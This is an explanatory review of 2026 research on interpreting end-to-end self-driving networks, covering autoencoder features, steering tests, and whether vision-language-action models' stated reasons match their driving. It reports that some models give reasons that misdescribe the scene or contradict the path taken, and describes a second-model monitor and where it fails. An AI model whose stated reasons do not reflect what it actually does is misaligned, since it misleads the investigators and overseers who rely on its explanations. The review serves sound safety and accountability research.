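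The autoencoder supplies only numbered features, so people have to name them. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, collect the recorded scenes in which a feature is strongest and look for what those scenes have in common. They also group features that respond similarly, trace which parts of the image contributed to a feature, and remove inputs one at a time to see which features change.

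They separate features that are active from features that affect the choice of path. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active because the car could have turned left. The feature counted against the path the network chose, which went straight.

To test whether a feature affects the path, a researcher changes its strength, rebuilds the layer's activity from the altered list, and runs the rest of the driving network. If the path changes, the feature influences it, at least in that scene.

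### When a feature's name and its effect differ

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two driving networks, GTRS and iPad, which rate many candidate paths and choose the highest-rated one. GTRS separately predicts each part of the rating, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights.

Motzkus and Bernhard found a group of GTRS features that respond to a vehicle ahead. These features influence the collision predictions, as they should, and do so more strongly for candidate paths that would probably hit the vehicle. But one "car ahead" feature also influences the prediction about traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the network learned this coincidental link from its training data, in which the car was often near a junction or a light when another vehicle was close.

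If a car had run a red light on an empty road, an investigator could simulate the same junction with and without a vehicle ahead. If the car stopped only behind another vehicle, that would be good evidence that it was relying on traffic instead of the light. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report such a test. They also traced the influence using only the ten scenes in which each feature was strongest, so the influence may be weaker in ordinary traffic.

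In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network that they built. It receives the view from one front camera, the car's movement over the last four seconds, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and picks one. Their autoencoder has 384 features, at most 24 of which can be active at once.

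The researchers grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four groups. In 98.3 percent of scenes, the most active group showed which instruction the network had received. This is a good check on the method because the instruction was a known input, but for the same reason it doesn't reveal how the network represents a street.

Their steering tests are more relevant to a failure. They used image-editing software to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, then noted which features changed. Next, they strengthened those features directly in the unedited images' processing. If a feature stands for a red light, it should become stronger when the light turns red, and strengthening it should make the car brake.

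The effect on braking was in the expected direction 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the effect.

Some single features worked much better as controls. Strengthening the best one for braking increased braking consistently in all 64 test scenes. Gagvani and colleagues associate this feature's group with fast driving on a straight road, so an engineer who named the feature after its group might not have guessed that it affects braking. For sharpness of turning, a feature's ordinary associations predicted the direction of its effect only 40 percent of the time. Naming a feature from the scenes in which it is active is therefore a poor way to learn what it does, compared with changing it and watching the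 car.

### How much the network uses its cameras

When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's images from the input to iPad, a driving network, none of the features changed, and they could not measure any influence of that camera on the output. If such a network changed lanes into a vehicle approaching from behind, an engineer might waste weeks studying how well the rear camera captured the vehicle. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other networks trained on NAVSIM, the public dataset they used, have the same weakness.

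Finding this didn't really require an autoencoder. Blanking the rear camera and comparing the paths the network chose with and without the camera feed would have revealed the same thing, and an operator could run that test on any network.

Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the features in their network's last layer depend on each input. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three route instructions and two histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving at about 6 metres a second. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the features, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 percent. The remaining 67 percent came from the instruction and the car's past movement.

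These shares don't show how much the car relies on its camera in traffic. The researchers tested every image with instructions to turn left and right, regardless of what the road allowed, which made the instruction matter more than it would on an ordinary drive. A small change in the features can also have a large effect. In one edited scene, turning the light red strongly shifted a small set of features and changed the path from driving on to a full stop.

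The result still gives an investigator something to test. Earlier researchers had found that a network can score well in open-loop tests using only the car's past movement, because a moving car usually keeps moving. If a car failed to stop, an engineer could rerun the scene with the same image but have the car approach more slowly. If the car then stopped well short of the hazard, she would still have to check whether the network had recognised the hazard or merely continued to drive slowly.

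### Higher scores after changing features

Putting an autoencoder into a driving network can worsen its driving, because later layers receive the rebuilt activity instead of the original. The version that Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS reproduced 99.5 percent of the variation in the layer, but the network's overall driving score on NAVSIM still fell from 0.524 to 0.496. With another version, which reproduced 98.1 percent, the score fell to 0.418, a loss of about a fifth. The small part of the activity that an autoencoder fails to reproduce can therefore affect the driving a great deal.

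They then switched off three features. One had a negative influence on several of the network's predictions, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The results look impressive:

| Part of the driving score | Autoencoder inserted | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
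| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score was also higher than the original network's 0.524. But the car made less progress, and Motzkus and Bernhard say it had become more conservative. A car that drives more slowly will often leave the road less and hit fewer things, whatever was wrong with it. Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three features represent, so readers can't tell from the result which mistake, if any, was corrected.

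They also don't report switching off three other features for comparison. That comparison matters because their scores varied considerably between autoencoders, even with every feature left on. The version with 1,024 features and 128 active at once scored 0.552, higher than the original network's score. Some of the gain from switching off the three features may therefore come from disturbing the layer in a way that happens to suit the benchmark.

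Gagvani and colleagues did include comparisons when they used features to improve their network. They trained a small additional network to correct the ratings of the 50 proposed paths. Giving it the autoencoder's features reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44 percent. Giving it the layer's original numbers reduced the error by 2.74 percent, and starting with a random encoder and training it for the task reduced it by 2.86 percent.

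About four-fifths of the improvement therefore did not require an autoencoder. The network's average error was 1.40 metres, so the 3.44 percent improvement is about 5 centimetres, and the autoencoder's advantage over the better comparison is less than 1 centimetre. This is modest evidence that the features contain useful information in a convenient form, but not evidence that they explain a failure.

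Both sets of results come from open-loop tests. The NAVSIM score at least accounts for collisions and departures from the road. Gagvani and colleagues measure distance from the path a human driver took, and a planned path can be 5 centimetres closer to the human's path on average and still clip a cone.

A closed-loop test could expose problems that neither score captures. A car made more cautious by switching off features might brake for harmless objects, then stop in moving freeway traffic. Changing a feature throughout a drive could also gradually push the car into positions absent from the network's training data. An operator using such a change as a quick repair would need to put it through the same release tests as any other software.

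### Whether stated reasons explain the driving

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and a path. For example, it might write "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead" and then produce a path along which the car slows down. An investigator can use that sentence as an explanation only if it is true of the scene and influenced the path. A model can learn to write plausible sentences and choose good paths without connecting the two.

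Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested ten driving models and three general models with 7,285 questions about what caused a car to behave as it did. One question might be whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Guessing would get 45.8 percent right. The best model, a general one with no specific training in driving, got 70.6 percent. Across the 13 models, the accuracy of a model's answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of its driving paths.

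This comparison can't show whether a particular model uses its own reasons, so the researchers tested that directly in one scene, where a car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced the model's stated reasons with five alternatives: a pedestrian was approaching, the light had turned red, the car should accelerate, it should turn left, or it should turn right. If the reasons determined the path, the five paths should have differed sharply.

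The new reasons had almost no effect on any of the four models tested as long as the camera images were available. When Chembu and colleagues hid the images, the path of one driving model, OpenREAD, began to follow the text. The path of another, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, didn't respond to the text even when they also hid the car's past movement. The two general models mostly produced meaningless paths without the images.

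Ignoring the text may have been right here. The light was green, and a car that relies on its cameras over a false sentence about a red light is safer than one that brakes hard for no reason. But if the text has no effect on the path, an investigator can't read it as the cause. The experiment is weak mainly because it covers a single scene and the researchers judged the effects from plots, without measuring how far the paths moved.

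In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using up to 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another. They edited each model's own reasons in five ways and measured how far the path moved on average. Because a model may react to any change in wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

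The table shows each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION's results come from the larger dataset and the others from the smaller one.

| Change to the stated reasons | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 26 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace them with meaningless filler | 17 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
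| Rewrite the decision | 10 | −1 | 15 | 19 |
| Negate the decision | 1 | 4 | 3 | 18 |

Deleting the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. With Alpamayo-1.5, however, deleting the reasons moved the path no more than paraphrasing them did, while replacing them with different reasons moved it by about half a metre on average and about 2 metres at the end of the path.

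This contradicts the earlier finding that Alpamayo-1.5 ignores its reasons, and the larger study deserves more weight. In a single scene with a clear green light, the images alone may determine what the car does. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) also cites a closed-loop study, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasons influence its driving while ORION's don't.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that a model's reasons are often weakly connected to its driving. Changing the meaning of the reasons, rather than removing them, always had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because a model without images may send the car almost anywhere, while changing its reasons from passing a stopped truck on the left to passing it on the right may correctly move the path by only a metre or two. Checking whether the path moved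 in the direction that matched the new reasons would be more informative.

They did make a similar check on unedited reasons. When AutoVLA's text said left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on the larger dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. So AutoVLA's statements were usually accurate even though its path hardly depended on them, presumably because the same images and instructions produced both. Alpamayo-1.5's path depended more on the text but often seemed to contradict it.

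Curved roads may explain part of that second result. A car that follows a right-hand curve with a radius of 200 metres for 60 metres ends up about 9 metres to the right of where it was heading. If it also moves one metre left around a truck, it still ends up about 8 metres to the right, and the test would count this as a contradiction. Alpamayo's reasons often describe small movements of this kind.

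Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by having people judge the paths against the road. They studied 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5 and first asked whether each stated reason was true, safe and logical. A third of the reasons failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a vehicle in the wrong lane. Of the 100 reasons that passed, 26 didn't match the path. This rate of contradiction is much lower than Manalu and colleagues found, but still far too high for an investigator to trust a stated reason without checking it.

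The reasons were also least reliable for lane changes. Yu and colleagues accepted 61 of 75 reasons that involved keeping to a lane, but only 16 of 42 that involved changing lanes. An investigator might need the lane-change reasons most, because a car that enters a closed lane has usually changed lanes to get there.

### Training and checking for agreement

Developers can respond to these findings by training models so that their reasons and paths match. In reinforcement learning, Nvidia rewards Alpamayo for giving good reasons, for planning a good path, and for making the two match. According to Chembu and colleagues, Nvidia added the third reward because rewarding good reasons alone had made the paths worse.

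The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested hadn't had this training, while Alpamayo-1.5 had. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changes in meaning, so the training may well have strengthened the connection. But it was no more likely to end up on the side it had stated, with 46 percent agreement compared with 49 percent for the untrained model.

Rewarding agreement may also make a model worse at answering questions about causes. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent. They suspect that the reward for agreement taught it to give reasons that fit ordinary driving, even when asked about something unusual. OpenREAD received a separate reward for correct answers, whatever path it chose, and scored only 2.3 percentage points below its parent. The explanation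 is plausible, but it rests on three models that differ in other ways, and nobody tested it by retraining one of them with a different reward.

Another response is to leave the model unchanged and check its output while it drives. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that uses a second AI model to judge whether the path matches the stated reason. Given only the path's coordinates, the monitor often mistook following a curve for changing lanes. Adding the path's position relative to the lane raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on which model served as judge. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches caught, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

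A mismatch seems to be a warning sign. Of the paths that contradicted a good reason, 27 percent were unsafe, compared with 3 percent of those that matched. But these percentages represent only 7 and 2 unsafe paths, and false alarms were common. The check also can't catch a model that misreads the scene and then follows its stated reason. For example, if the model wrongly describes the right lane as open and the car moves into it, the reason and path still match.

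The monitor might be more useful after a failure than during a drive. A false alarm could make a car brake without cause on a freeway, but would take only a few minutes of an engineer's time in a search of old recordings. Engineers could use the monitor to find other moments when the car's actions didn't follow from its reasons, then replay them in simulation.

### What an investigator could learn during a halt

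The published explanations of the Uber and Cruise crashes rely on what the software had recorded about the people the cars hit, such as their position, class or predicted path. With an end-to-end network, investigators may have to recover that kind of information from the network's internal features before they can explain a crash.

Suppose cars with an end-to-end network have entered five closed lanes marked by widely spaced cones and avoided five others. An engineer runs all ten recordings through an autoencoder with 384 features. One feature is weaker at every closure the cars entered than at any they avoided, so she suspects that the network failed to recognise the cones.

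At this stage she has only a hypothesis, and it may be a poor one. A feature unrelated to the failure has a 1 in 252 chance of dividing the ten closures in exactly this way, so among 384 features she should expect one or two to do so by chance. With ten different closures of each kind, the expected number would fall to about 0.002.

She can then test the hypothesis on the network. In a closed-loop simulation of a failure, she strengthens the feature to the level it had at the closures the cars avoided. If the car now stays out of the closed lane, she weakens the feature at a closure it had avoided and checks whether it enters the lane. She also makes equally large changes to other, randomly chosen features, and checks that the altered car still drives normally on open roads. Without those checks, she might conclude that the car had recognised the cones when the change had only made it more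 cautious in general.

If the car passes all these tests, she has fairly strong evidence that the feature affects whether the car enters the lane. This is comparable to correcting the lane label in a car with separate programs. If strengthening the feature changes nothing, the fault may lie in a later part of the network, or the feature may not represent cones.

The finding is most useful when she returns to simulation. Normally, she learns from each run only whether the car entered the lane. If she also tracks the feature, she may see it weaken steadily as she moves the cones further apart, well before the car makes a mistake. She can vary the light, rain and cone colour in the same way, and concentrate her runs on whatever weakens the feature most.

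She can also search the fleet's ordinary recordings for places where cones were plainly visible but the feature was weak. At most of them, the car will have driven past without incident because it had no reason to move into the closed lane, so ordinary testing would count them as successes. She can recreate these places in simulation, give the car a reason to move over, and see whether it enters the closed lane. If many of them are on city streets, keeping the cars off freeways won't be enough to contain the fault.

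She should include some closures chosen at random, so that she doesn't see only those selected using the feature. If the car fails just as often at the random closures, the feature is a poor predictor of failure.

None of this would prove that a repair had removed the fault. The autoencoder leaves out part of the layer's activity, and that part can affect the driving score. The network may also represent the same thing in several places, as GTRS does with a vehicle ahead, so correcting one feature may leave another that produces the same mistake.

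Rare hazards are also a problem because an autoencoder learns mostly from common scenes. Before grouping their 384 features, Gagvani and colleagues set aside 125 because those features were active in fewer than 0.5 percent of scenes, too few to measure reliable correlations. But someone investigating a rare failure might need those features. An unusual closure may even be too rare for the autoencoder to have learned a feature for it.

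Retraining the network to repair it also changes its internal numbers. A feature that represented cones in the old version may represent something else in the new one, or nothing recognisable, so the engineer would have to train another autoencoder and look for a cone feature again. Even if that feature responded strongly to every cone, she would still have to show that the car stays out of closed lanes, including closures that were not used in the diagnosis.

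To run these tests, an outside investigator would first need the network itself and the raw recordings, and the operator holds both. If the operator provides only a named feature and a picture of the scenes that activate it, a regulator can't check whether the feature affects the driving. The regulator could reasonably ask for the results of strengthening and weakening the feature, and of doing the same to features chosen at random.
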